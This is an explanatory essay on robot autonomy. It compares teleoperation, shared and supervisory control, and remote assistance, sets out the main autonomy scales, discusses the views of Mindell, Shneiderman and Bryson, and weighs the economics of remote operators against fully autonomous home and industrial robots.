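# Will Robots Extend Human Agency or Act as Autonomous Agents in the Coming Years?

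## What separates a robot that extends a person from one that acts on its own

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in them under computer control. Robots differ widely in how much of that movement a person chooses. A surgeon at a console steers every motion of a surgical robot's instruments, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner steers itself around the living room while its owner is at work. Robot autonomy is the degree to which a robot senses, plans and acts without a person choosing each action, and engineers have drawn up scales of it since at least the 1970s. Some researchers expect robots to remain tools that extend human skill, some expect them to become independent decision-makers, and others expect control to stay shared through about 2030.

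A robot extends a person's agency when the person sets the goal and directs the action, and the robot adds reach, strength, precision or speed. Sheridan (1989) described remote control of machines as extending the human ability to sense and manipulate. An autonomous agent, as the term is used here, is a robot that chooses how to pursue a task and acts on that choice without waiting for a person's approval. It doesn't need to want anything or invent its own goals. Most working robots fall somewhere between the two.

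### One cup, five arrangements

Suppose a person in an armchair wants a cup from the kitchen and owns a wheeled robot with one arm.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot moment by moment from a distance. They watch its camera feed and move a joystick left to move the gripper left. The robot carries out these movements in another room and does very little on its own.

Under shared autonomy, the person's commands and the robot's own decisions together determine what the robot does. For example, when an owner pushes a joystick roughly towards a shelf, the software estimates which of three cups the owner wants and bends the gripper's path towards its handle. A rule called arbitration sets how much weight the command and the robot's choice each receive. The person and the robot can also take turns, which Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*,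 call exchanged control, as distinct from simultaneous control. An owner might carry a robot vacuum from room to room, for instance, and leave it to clean each room alone.

In supervisory control, a person oversees the robot instead of directing each movement. The owner taps the cup on a tablet, checks the route the robot proposes and watches it carry out the steps. If the gripper closes beside the handle, the owner stops and corrects it. An intervention is any moment when a person corrects, advises or takes over from a robot during a task.

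With remote assistance, the owner says "bring me the blue cup" and goes back to reading. The robot plans and moves by itself until it reaches a problem it cannot solve, such as a tea towel covering the cup. It then sends a request to a worker in a support centre, who looks through the robot's cameras and replies that the towel is safe to lift but does not move the robot's arm.

Full autonomy removes the support centre. The robot lifts the towel, picks another cup, or comes back empty-handed and reports that it failed.

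| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the movements | Who can stop the robot | Who notices an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Owner | Owner | Owner, by releasing the controls | Owner, if the camera shows it |
| Shared autonomy | Owner, though the robot has to infer it | Owner and robot together | Owner; often the robot too | Either |
| Supervisory control | Owner | Robot, within the owner's plan | Owner; often the robot too | Owner, while watching |
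| Autonomy with remote assistance | Owner; the assistant may revise it | Robot, sometimes along a route from the assistant | Robot; anyone near a stop button | Robot, which must then send a request |
| Full autonomy | Owner, perhaps only in general terms | Robot | Robot; anyone near a stop button | Robot, or whoever finds the broken cup |

The decisions in the table's columns pass from person to robot at different points, if they pass at all. A person sets the goal in every row, so goal-setting alone barely helps distinguish the two kinds of robot. The power to stop the robot helps almost as little, since a designer can add a stop button to a machine that makes every other decision itself. The choice of movements passes to the robot early, between teleoperation and supervisory control.

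The last column changes later and probably matters more for safety. A robot that depends on remote assistance has to detect its own difficulty before a person can help. If its software mistakes a glass vase for a cup with high confidence, it sends no request, and nobody learns of the mistake until the vase breaks. An attentive supervisor would have seen the mistake coming. But attention is a weak point of supervision. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the operators of automated workplaces as people with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

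All four questions can have different answers for the same robot. For example, a grandmother asks for a cup, and the robot's planner picks the path. A support worker watching the camera feed says through the robot's speaker that the cup is cracked, so the grandmother's grandson presses the stop button. We can't say whether "a human" controls this robot without specifying which human and which part of the job.

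Regulators and standards bodies have encountered the same issue with vehicles. ISO's (2025) standard for remote support of low-speed automated vehicles models a single vehicle as moving between automated, remotely assisted and remotely driven states. A French decree of August 2022 also divides the human roles, separating the operator who carries out remote interventions from a supervisor who checks that operators follow the procedures (summarised in DGITM, 2024).

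### Ten levels, four functions, six kinds of driving

The oldest of the well-known scales comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their manipulators from a distance. The scale sets out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Most later writers use the condensed form below.

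1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and afterwards always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines.
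10. It decides and acts, and ignores the person.

The important step is from level 5 to level 6, where the owner's silence no longer prevents the robot from acting. If the owner dozes off in the armchair, the cup stays on the shelf at level 5, but the robot fetches it at level 6. A robot therefore counts as an autonomous agent, as defined above, from level 6 up.

The list measures the computer's authority over a decision and its duty to report. It gives one number, but a real robot needs several. The cup-fetching robot may keep its balance at level 10, choose its route at level 7 and select the cup at level 4, all at the same time. The list also places human control and machine control at opposite ends of a single line, so more of one means less of the other. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman later rejected that assumption and gave each its own axis.

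Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single number with a profile covering four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A teleoperated robot whose software outlines every cup in the camera image scores high on the two information functions and low on decision. The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, and the paper opens by warning that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it.

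A profile still leaves out how difficult the environment is and how often the automation fails. It may also predict operators' behavior poorly. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning accepted his point that such models are based on human information processing and may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. They want more research on the real operating environments designers face and less on constrained, artificial tasks.

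The scale with the most legal and commercial influence covers only road vehicles. *J3016* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving features into six levels by who performs the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events and planning manoeuvres. At Level 0 the driver does all of this. A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both, while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the system performs the whole task under stated conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can also bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help when it cannot continue. Level 5 removes the limits on where the system can drive. The task excludes deciding whether, when and where to go at every level, so people also set the goal here.

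In 2021, SAE International added a distinction to its driving automation standard that is relevant to every kind of robot. In remote driving, a distant person brakes, steers or accelerates in real time, and the standard does not count this as automation. In remote assistance, a distant person gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the vehicle still does all the driving. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, gave an example in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A driverless vehicle comes up behind a double-parked car and can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. She said the vehicle is Level 3 if someone in the operations centre steers it round with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the vehicle makes the manoeuvre itself.

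The standard is a little more lenient than the interview suggests. In one of its examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle breaks down and parks itself at the roadside, and a remote driver then brings it home. The vehicle keeps its level because it reached safety unaided before the remote driver took over. In another example, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle still counts as driving itself even though a person made the judgement on which the trip depended, which makes it hard to equate Level 4 with independent judgement.

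The border is not quite settled. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance and uses "remote" only for people beyond line of sight of the vehicle. SAE International, by contrast, would count someone in the back seat holding down a parking button on the key fob as a remote driver. United Nations experts drafting rules for automated driving failed to agree on separate definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to replace the acknowledgement of this with a statement that the two terms were never meant to differ.

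J3016's levels are easy to misread because they record what a manufacturer intended. SAE International states that no test or set of tests can conclusively verify a level. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still classified as the person ready to take over, and a Level 4 test car is still Level 4 with a safety driver at the wheel. So two robotaxi fleets could both be Level 4 even if one requests help every mile and the other every thousand miles. Judging whether robots act alone in practice requires knowing how often they get help, which none of the three scales includes.

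### How loosely people use the word "autonomy"

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" because it considers even the most advanced driving systems not to be self-governing, since they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Robotics researchers have been less strict. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 research papers from four leading venues in human-robot interaction, all with some form of the word in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label, and 235 defined it, 98 explicitly and 137 by implication. The rest used it only when summarizing earlier work or describing people rather than robots.

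Researchers define robot autonomy in different ways. In their review, Kim and colleagues sorted the definitions into six forms, and a paper could fall under more than one. Operational autonomy, the absence of a human operator while the robot runs, was by far the most common, appearing in 178 papers. Shared autonomy appeared in 49 and cognitive autonomy, a capacity to reason and decide, in 34. Only 18 papers defined autonomy as behaviour that nobody specified in advance. Four defined it as freedom of movement or energy supply, and three as working towards a goal the robot represents internally, which the review calls intentional autonomy. Researchers have mostly measured whether a person is absent, and have said much less about whether the robot chooses anything.

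Experiments on how a robot's autonomy affects trust have produced conflicting results. Kim and colleagues point to one study in which more autonomy led people to trust a robot more and another in which it led them to trust a robot less. They explain that the first study varied human intervention while the second varied the robot's apparent mental abilities, so the findings could both be true.

They propose treating the person's involvement and the robot's involvement as independent quantities. A teleoperated robot has a busy operator and contributes no goal-directed behaviour. A drone swarm can have an equally busy operator while the drones also do a great deal. A robot that wanders at random has no operator and no goal, so it is fully autonomous by the first measure and not at all autonomous by the second. A single scale from manual to automatic would place it near the automatic end, which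 seems wrong for a robot with no goal.

### Feeling in control and being in control

People also form impressions of who is acting, and these match the facts only loosely. *Perspectives on agency* (Takayama, 2011) distinguishes the agency a person perceives in the moment from the agency they attribute on reflection. An owner may cheer on a robot vacuum that seems to be struggling with a rug, then sincerely say that it is only a machine. Takayama sees no hypocrisy in this, since the owner is taking a different perspective each time.

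Skilled operators show the opposite pattern. An expert surgeon using a da Vinci, a teleoperated surgical system, experiences the robot as part of their own body during the operation but regards it afterwards as another machine in the hospital. Takayama calls such tools "invisible-in-use" and says that reliability, predictability and feedback without perceptible delay help users stop noticing them. But people see a robot as more of an agent when it disagrees with them or cheats at a game, even if its abilities are unchanged.

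A person's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action and its results, is poor evidence of whether the person or the robot is making the decisions. Takayama's example is anti-lock braking, which overrides the driver's foot many times a second, yet drivers still experience the braking as their own. A laggy teleoperated arm could easily have the opposite effect, so that the operator has total control but doesn't feel it. Designers can aim to make a robot feel like a tool without leaving the choices to the user, and surveys of users will not reveal the difference.

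### Two hard cases

A pre-programmed factory arm welds the same seam all day without an operator, so it is highly autonomous by the most common definition in the research literature. But it makes no decisions, because an engineer fixed each movement beforehand. A simple arm will repeat those movements even when a door panel is missing. Sheridan and Verplank's list oddly puts the arm at level 10 because it consults no one, even though it has no decisions to make. Rating the four functions separately describes it better, because action is fully automated and the other three are not automated at all. SAE International similarly classifies conventional cruise control, the nearest equivalent on the road, as Level 0 because it holds a speed but does not respond to events outside the vehicle.

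By the definitions used here, the arm extends its engineer's agency, because a person set the goal and directed the action in advance, and the machine added strength and precision. But "extension" suggests that someone is in charge while the arm is moving, and nobody is when it works in an empty cell. Who notices an error is therefore a separate question, and for this arm the answer may well be nobody.

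The second case is a robot that follows a program its user wrote. Whether such a robot extends its user or acts on its own depends on how much the program leaves open. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two programs for the same robot. In one, the robot goes forward a metre, turns left and goes forward another metre. The other gives it only a goal to navigate to, so the robot has to find the path and adapt when something blocks it. The same person could have written both programs, so authorship does not settle the question.

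Many programs fall in between. A user might program a robot to close its gripper and, if the force reading stays low, open it, shift two centimetres and try again. The user foresaw that branch, so the robot has only a little latitude. Kim and colleagues consider counting the "if" statements in the code, or the variety of surroundings in which the robot can run, but concede that it remains unclear how to measure this kind of autonomy. They note that in each case the programming still determines what the robot does in a given situation.

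That concession brings back SAE International's objection that a machine that obeys commands does not govern itself. Kim and colleagues reply that a grounded child must follow its parents' rules but still has some autonomy. The comparison is loose, since a child has wishes of its own, but the practical point holds. If autonomy required freedom from every human instruction, no robot would have any, and we could not use the word to distinguish a welding arm from a robotaxi. We can distinguish them with a weaker test, which is whether the robot chooses the means to a given end.

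A robot can seem like someone else even to a person who helped program it. Takayama describes a developer who took a beer from a PR2, a research robot running autonomous code he had helped write. Takayama suggests that the robot could still feel like a waiter to him in that moment.

People specify even less of how newer robots move. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, and engineers train it on examples instead of programming each movement. When an owner tells a robot that uses such a model to bring the blue cup, the owner sets the goal, but neither the owner nor the manufacturer specifies the gripper's path. If the robot starts without waiting for approval, it is an autonomous agent on this errand, even if it does what the owner asked.

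## The view that robots will extend people's abilities

David Mindell, Ben Shneiderman and Joanna Bryson all think that the fact that a robot is working for someone matters more than whether it chooses how to do the work. A robot that plans its own path to a cup, for example, is still fetching the cup for a person. Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT, is the only one of the three who is really making a forecast, which he bases on what became of earlier robots. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, makes a claim about good design, and Bryson, a computer scientist who writes on ethics, makes one about how people ought to build and describe robots.

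### What became of autonomous machines at sea and in the air

Mindell's book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) covers places where people have relied on robots for thirty or forty years, often because people could not go there themselves. Engineers repeatedly set out to build robots for these places that needed no human involvement, then added human controls once the robots entered real use. In a talk at Google that year, Mindell rejected three ideas as myths: that technology progresses from direct human involvement to remote control and then to full autonomy; that machines replace human jobs one for one, when they more often change the work or add to it; and that robots should operate entirely on their own.

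Mindell began his career with undersea robots at Woods Hole, an oceanographic institution in Massachusetts. The lab's main robot, Jason, hung from a ship by a fibre-optic cable. In *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, an excerpt from his book, Mindell (2015) recalls that Jason had only enough computing power on board to run its lights, instruments and thrusters. Even when it held a constant depth "automatically", a computer on the ship was controlling it. He compares Jason to a telescope, because the crew looked through it. If someone bumped a chair in the control room, the person sitting in it could briefly believe the robot had hit a rock.

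Mindell and his colleagues were convinced that autonomous vehicles would come next. Engineers did build them, but gave them acoustic links to the ship, and later built hybrids that switch between remote and autonomous operation. About twenty years after Mindell joined the lab, a younger engineer there, James Kinsey, planned to have vehicles track faint traces of hot water and minerals back to vents on the seafloor, and wrote probabilistic models of how the plumes spread. Kinsey came to think that he had focused on the wrong kind of autonomy, since each model contained assumptions that might fail in a new place. When a vehicle suddenly headed south-west, the crew also couldn't tell whether the turn was a decision or a malfunction.

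Mindell says some airlines have backed away from autoland, which lands an aircraft without the pilot touching the controls. They prefer head-up displays, which project guidance onto the pilot's view of the runway. The space shuttle had an autoland system, but no crew ever used it to land. The software still worked out the path and showed cues on a display, which the commander followed using a joystick.

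### The Apollo 11 landing

Mindell's best-known example is the first Moon landing, on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong never switched off the lander's computer, though in the popular story he did so at the last minute and landed by hand. Don Eyles, who helped program the computer, published a minute-by-minute account in 2004. In a NASA presentation, *Apollo Lunar Landing Experience Report*, Eppler (2023) recommends Mindell's earlier book *Digital Apollo* as the best source on how the astronauts and the computer worked together.

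According to Mindell, the engineers first imagined a computer with two buttons, one for going to the Moon and one for coming home. The lander that flew required much more of its crew. Buzz Aldrin had to press a key before the engine lit. The landing radar measured the craft's height, but the computer could not use the readings until the crew and mission control approved them. At that stage, the readings differed from the computer's own estimate by about 2,900 feet.

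Then a 1202 alarm appeared, meaning that the computer had more work than it had time for, because a faulty connection to a different radar was using about 13% of its capacity. The software restarted and the descent went on. In Houston, Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer, had to say whether to continue or abort, and he said "go". Five such alarms occurred in all.

At about 7,400 feet the lander tipped forward so that the crew could see the ground. The computer displayed an angle, and Armstrong looked along a scale on his window at that angle to see where an automatic landing would put him, which was among big rocks just short of a large crater. At 650 feet he flipped a switch from automatic to "attitude hold". He now used his joystick to set how fast the craft tilted, and the autopilot held the angle whenever he let go. At 430 feet he took control of the rate of descent too. Each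 flick of a toggle switch made the craft sink one foot per second faster or slower, and the computer adjusted the engine to match. He flew over the rocks and landed about two and a half minutes after flipping the first switch.

Mindell calls this kind of arrangement the "perfect five", after the midpoint of the ten-level scale. He uses the number loosely to mean a machine whose automatic functions a person can turn on and off as the situation changes. He thinks such a machine is harder to build than a fully autonomous one. He compares the American spacecraft with Soviet ones of the period, which had analogue computers, were highly automated and left the crew little discretion. The Americans had the more advanced computer and used it to give astronauts finer control.

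The Apollo 11 landing is good evidence for keeping a person in control, because Armstrong could see the boulders, whereas the landing radar measured only distance and speed. But a computer fault was partly why he chose his spot so late. He said afterwards that the alarms had kept the crew's attention inside the cabin when they would normally have been studying the landing site. Nobody knows whether the automatic landing would have ended badly.

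Mindell later worked with Aurora Flight Sciences on a full-size cargo helicopter for the US Office of Naval Research. It scanned the ground with a laser and chose its own landing zone. Marines who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan told the engineers they were horrified by the thought of a ten-ton helicopter bearing down on them. So the engineers let a marine on the ground, after 15 minutes of training, give it a few simple commands, such as abort, circle or pick another zone. Armstrong's technical reason for human control no longer applied, because the helicopter could sense the ground itself. A person still had some control, but through these commands instead of a joystick. The helicopter may already count as an autonomous agent, depending on whether it waits for the marine's answer.

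Mindell might say that this makes no difference, because he finds a "wrapper" of human control around every apparently autonomous system, and he counts programming as a way of building human intentions into a machine. Taken that broadly, his claim is true of any robot that people built, so it can't help us predict how much people will do while robots work in 2030. The narrower claim, that people will go on directing robots during the work itself, could turn out to be false. Mindell applied it to cars in *Robots and us*, an October 2015 interview with MIT News, where he predicted that the fully driverless car would not be the most successful model. We can now check that prediction against the record of robotaxis.

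### Control and automation as separate axes

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) places automation and human control on separate axes instead of a single line, so a design can be high on both. Shneiderman later expanded the paper into a book (2022).

Shneiderman's example of a design that is high on both automation and human control is a phone camera. It sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the person frames the picture, decides when to take it and can touch the screen to move the focus. An airbag is high on automation and low on human control, because a crash leaves no time for a person to decide. Shneiderman does not plot surgical robots, but he describes them as automation that lets surgeons make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach places, which would put them near the camera. A piano is high on human control and low on automation,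 which suits its purpose because people want to play it themselves.

Shneiderman illustrates the four combinations of low and high human control and automation with a device that gives morphine to patients in pain. A plain drip delivers a fixed amount, so it is low in both. A more automated version varies the dose by time of day and by readings from sensors on the body, but it cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. Another version gives the patient a trigger and blocks further doses for six to ten minutes after each one. His preferred design keeps the trigger, so the patient has as much control as before, but automates more of the work. It uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of the devices.

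He supports some limits on human control because people make deadly mistakes. For example, pilots can engage reverse thrust only when a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. He also warns against too much automation, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. An automatic system on the plane relied on a single sensor, the manual did not mention the system, and nobody had trained the pilots to switch it off.

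Shneiderman does not precisely define control, so it is hard to place robots on his axes. He rates a lift high on both, although its passengers only call it, choose a floor and watch the display. A robotaxi passenger who enters a destination and follows the route on a screen has about as much control, yet Shneiderman describes the self-driving cars of 2020 as having too little human control. The surgical robot poses the opposite problem, because the surgeon steers every motion and its "automation" only turns hand movements into finer ones, with no choices by the robot. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. His axes show that designers need not always give up control to gain automation, but without such measures, readers cannot use the axes to tell how much control the user of a particular robot has.

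Recent writers have applied the framework to AI in general. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents over-automation and over-control as failures with different risks. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) is stricter than Shneiderman because it treats high autonomy with low human control as a problem in itself. Its example is trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react. But an airbag also acts before anyone can react, and Shneiderman accepts it because engineers understand the task well and have tested the device thoroughly. By his reasoning, a household robot could also be acceptable for some jobs, if the job were as well understood and the robot as thoroughly tested.

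### Tools that people own

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) says that robots should be servants that people own. She thinks having servants is good and useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. People design, make, own and operate robots, and they determine a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it will learn, so no robot would exist or act without human decisions. She concludes that people remain responsible for robots. When a tool causes damage, the operator is normally at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was badly made, and she sees no reason to treat a robot differently.

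She worries that talk of robots as moral agents lets companies avoid responsibility. Her example is an unstaffed railway station that works well on most days. When a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. The company has saved a salary, and passengers now expect from it only what a machine can do.

She therefore advises manufacturers to avoid human-like bodies where they can, give owners access to the robot's program, mass-produce the body and back up the memory elsewhere. Then nobody would hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. For people who dislike the idea of a servant, she suggests that a robot can be seen as an extension of its owner if it has no goals except those it takes from the owner. In *Let Robots Be Robots*, a talk written in 2019, Schnapp also objects to humanoid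 robots but rejects the servant comparison, preferring "social appliances" that extend and transform human agency.

The philosopher Steve Petersen disputes the assumption that robots will always be mere things. He thinks people could create artificial persons with full ethical standing, and owning such a robot would need a defence that Bryson does not give. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson repeats her answer that people are obliged not to build any AI to which they would have obligations. This rule works for manufacturers if they obey it and can recognise in advance which AIs would create such obligations.

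Bryson's argument that robots are tools applies even when people don't steer them. She says that an autonomous robot has its own motivations and makes its own decisions, but that people choose those motivations and design how it decides. The robot that finds its own path to the cup is therefore a tool in her sense and an autonomous agent in the sense used here. Her argument is about how to describe robots and who is responsible for them, and it gives no reason to expect that they will do less on their own.

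### Four premises

Together, these writers offer a case that runs roughly like this:

1. Real settings keep producing situations that nobody planned for.
2. People handle those situations better than robots do.
3. Users value control over their machines.
4. Someone must be answerable for what a robot does.

If all four hold, the robots that succeed outside the laboratory should be the ones that people direct.

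Surprises are common. Shneiderman's list for cars includes snow-covered roads, vandalism, construction zones and police officers directing traffic. In Automated's *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026), a podcast interview from May, the roboticist Daniela Rus still considers reliable work outside controlled laboratories the real challenge. But engineers can remove surprises from a setting. Lifts had human operators until an automated design with several layers of safety equipment replaced them, and Shneiderman agrees that computers can take more control as a setting becomes standardised. Mindell's examples come largely from the ocean floor, space and the battlefield, which nobody can standardise, so his sample leaves out many of the places where full automation was most likely to succeed. Warehouses, for example, are relatively easy to standardise,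 though family kitchens probably are not.

People do not always handle surprises better than machines, as the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, and the automatic system shut off, leaving the pilots in control. One pulled the stick back while the other pushed it forward. Mindell believes their manual skills had clearly declined. He also points out that engineers could have programmed the aircraft to hold itself steady for quite a while without those sensors, so better software would have handled the surprise better than the crew did. He concludes that designers should improve handovers, but the crash is equally good evidence for having fewer of them. People are most likely to do better than a machine when they are practised, attentive and well informed, and automation tends to make them less so in all three respects. Shneiderman lists loss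 of skill and vigilance among the difficult questions that remain.

The evidence that users value control comes mostly from professionals. Astronauts and shuttle commanders wanted to fly because flying was their job, and Kinsey observed that people like to know where their equipment is when they have paid a lot for it. Consumers may feel differently. Paying passengers now ride in robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, although Mindell said in 2015 that people were uncomfortable with giving control of driving to a big, opaque corporation. Someone who buys a robot to do the laundry presumably wants to think about laundry less. They might want to be able to stop the robot or tell it to leave out a wool jumper, but they would have little need to steer it by hand.

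The premise that someone must be answerable for what a robot does is the easiest to accept, whatever the law eventually says about who that is, but it gives the least support to the conclusion that robots will extend people's abilities. A dishwasher's maker is answerable for a flood in the kitchen even though nobody controls the machine while it runs. Detailed logs and a known owner would meet much of the need for accountability, and neither requires anyone to be watching the robot when an accident happens.

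These premises make a good case for having a person who can veto and correct a robot's actions and answer for them, but a much weaker case for having a person direct its movements, which is what extending someone's agency means here.

### Learned control and ordinary owners

The main objection to Mindell's history is that it may be out of date. Kinsey had to write down in advance how a plume behaves, and his vehicles were only as good as his guesses. A robot trained on examples may cope with a cup or a rug that no programmer described. If earlier robots failed in the field because of hand-written assumptions, decades of such failures are weak evidence about machines that don't depend on those assumptions in the same way.

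Mindell's machines were also expensive, and experts ran them. Jason's pilot compared the job to playing an arcade game that takes thousand-dollar bills instead of quarters. The control van had stations for a pilot, an engineer and a navigator, and room for a chief scientist and ten or twenty others. No household can provide a crew like that. Supervising Jason closely made sense because losing it would have cost far more, but a robot that saves half an hour of housework is worthless if it needs half an hour of supervision.

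Defenders of the extension view can reply that learning worsens one of Kinsey's problems, the difficulty of telling a robot's decision from a malfunction. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, explained on the podcast Automated in July 2026 that machine learning has moved ahead of theory, so teams increasingly build systems they do not yet fully understand and then study how they behave. A crew that could not tell a decision from a malfunction in a hand-written program is unlikely to find it easier with a neural network. This reply is strong where mistakes have serious consequences, but weaker for a robot that sorts socks, because its owner can tolerate an occasional unexplained mistake.

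Supporters of this view also argue that people without expertise can direct complicated machines if engineers design for it from the start. The marine who directed the cargo helicopter needed only 15 minutes of training, and hundreds of millions of people control a highly automated camera with no training. Directing a machine still takes some attention, though good design can reduce how much.

Mindell now puts more emphasis on how long change takes. In Deployed's *The Demo Was Never the Hard Part* (2026), a podcast interview from June, he argued that industrial transformation takes about thirty years and that the real automation problem is too few robots. On that schedule, learned control would change rather little by 2030. But he has always described his case as empirical, and he said in 2015 that he could be wrong in twenty years. In Becoming Radical's *When Machines and People Team Up*,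 another recent interview, he said he was prepared for robots to cross "some usability threshold" and suddenly seem to be everywhere. No one could predict the timing of such a shift from a thirty-year average.

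## The view that robots will decide and act on their own

Many of the people who build robots think that Mindell's "usability threshold" is only a few years away. They include people at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and at Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. 1X and Figure also make humanoids, and Physical Intelligence trains general-purpose models to control many kinds of robot. These companies accept that people still help robots, but see this as a stage on the way to robots that do whole jobs alone. Most of them have robots to sell or investors to persuade, so their forecasts need checking against what happened later, but we can judge their arguments separately.

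### Choosing means and choosing ends

An autonomous agent, as defined earlier, has to choose only its means. The companies do not claim that their robots also choose their ends by deciding for themselves which tasks are worth doing. In January 2026, 1X announced that its home robot, NEO, could "turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action", but a person still has to give the prompt. Elon Musk said of Optimus that month, "You can basically ask it to do anything you'd like", according to the transcript in Gigafact's *By the end of next year I think would be selling humanoid* (2026). A Waymo car likewise goes where its passenger tells it to.

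Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, described a much longer prompt in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The owner would tell the robot once that they want dinner at six, clean laundry on Saturdays and a check-in every Monday about the shopping, and the robot would work from those instructions for six months or a year.

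The owner still sets the goals here, but so loosely that the robot has to set many smaller ones. It must decide, for instance, whether Thursday's leftovers count as dinner and whether a stained shirt is worth a second wash. An owner who has never thought about the shirt has not set a goal for it, so the robot must choose one. As tasks get longer, it therefore becomes harder to separate choosing a goal from choosing how to reach it, even if nobody builds a robot with wishes of its own.

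The makers sometimes describe their robots much as Mindell would. When 1X (2026) announced the opening of its Californian factory in April, its head of manufacturing, Vikram Kothari, said that NEO "extends human capability so people can achieve more with their time". He seems to mean only what Bryson would, that the robot works for someone, since an owner who is out while NEO folds shirts isn't directing it. Although the two camps agree about whom robots should serve, they still differ over how much of the work people will direct.

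### What a full-time operator costs

The economic case for autonomy is that people usually buy robots to save labour. If one person remotely operates one robot all day, the customer pays for as many human hours as before, plus the robot. A company that wants to sell millions of robots therefore has to make them work alone most of the time.

The hourly cost of a supervised robot is the hourly cost of the robot itself plus its share of the operator's wage, which is divided equally among the robots the operator supervises. In a hypothetical example, a robot costs $6 an hour in purchase price, repairs and electricity, and operators and local workers both earn $25 an hour.

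| Robots per operator | Robot | Share of operator's wage | Total per hour | Compared with a local worker at $25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $25.00 | $31.00 | $6.00 more |
| 5 | $6.00 | $5.00 | $11.00 | $14.00 less |
| 40 | $6.00 | $0.63 | $6.63 | $18.37 less |

With one robot per operator, the robot can never cost less than the local worker, even if the hardware becomes almost free. With five robots per operator, it costs less than half as much as the worker. These totals generously assume that the robot works as fast as a person. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from November 2026, describes an early press trial in which a remotely controlled NEO took two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. If a robot takes twice as long as a person, the five-robot arrangement costs $22 for the same work and most of the saving disappears.

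Moving from one robot per operator to five saves $20 an hour per robot. Moving from five to forty saves a little over $4 more, and removing the operator would save another 63 cents. Companies therefore have a strong financial reason to stop steering robots continuously, but very little to gain from removing the last person. A company will probably keep paying 63 cents an hour per robot to have someone on call for problems such as a tea towel covering the cup.

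1X faces the same pressure at its actual prices. It offers NEO for $499 a month. At $25 an hour, that would pay for just under 20 hours of an operator's time, with nothing left for the robot. In its market-research page *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*, Sacra expects the company to move its operators from doing chores to handling only unusual cases.

The best objection is that remote work can be profitable without any autonomy. If an operator in another country earns $5 an hour, one operator per robot costs $11 an hour in total, the same as five robots per operator at $25. Some companies do hire abroad. SFist's *Some Waymo robotaxis get assistance from remote workers in the Philippines* (2026) reported that Waymo admitted doing so to the US Senate, and TechYes (2026) reported that about half of Waymo's remote assistants on duty at any time are in the Philippines. But these workers advise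 the cars instead of driving them, so Waymo combines lower wages with autonomy. 1X's operators do move the robot's arms, but they work in the United States, so the economic argument applies in full.

Remote work can also save money when it removes a person from danger. Suppose a worker in a radioactive building costs $150 an hour once the employer has paid for protective equipment and short shifts. A teleoperated robot at $31 an hour is then much cheaper, and the same reasoning justified using a whole crew to operate Mindell's undersea robots. In October 2026, Musk said that Tesla would first supply Optimus to outside companies for jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. Of these, the dangerous jobs least need an autonomous robot, because a remotely operated one can cost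 less than sending a person.

Believers in autonomy can reply that there are not enough operators. Tesla has designed its Optimus production line for a million robots a year, and with one operator each, every year's output would need a million more people per shift. They can also say that autonomy saves money even when wages are low, since an operator paid $5 an hour who looks after five robots cuts the hourly cost from $11 to $7. But that saves only $4 an hour, compared with $20 when wages are high, so a company has much less reason to pay for the research. The economic pressure for autonomy should be strongest for ordinary work in rich countries, particularly where customers or regulators insist on local operators.

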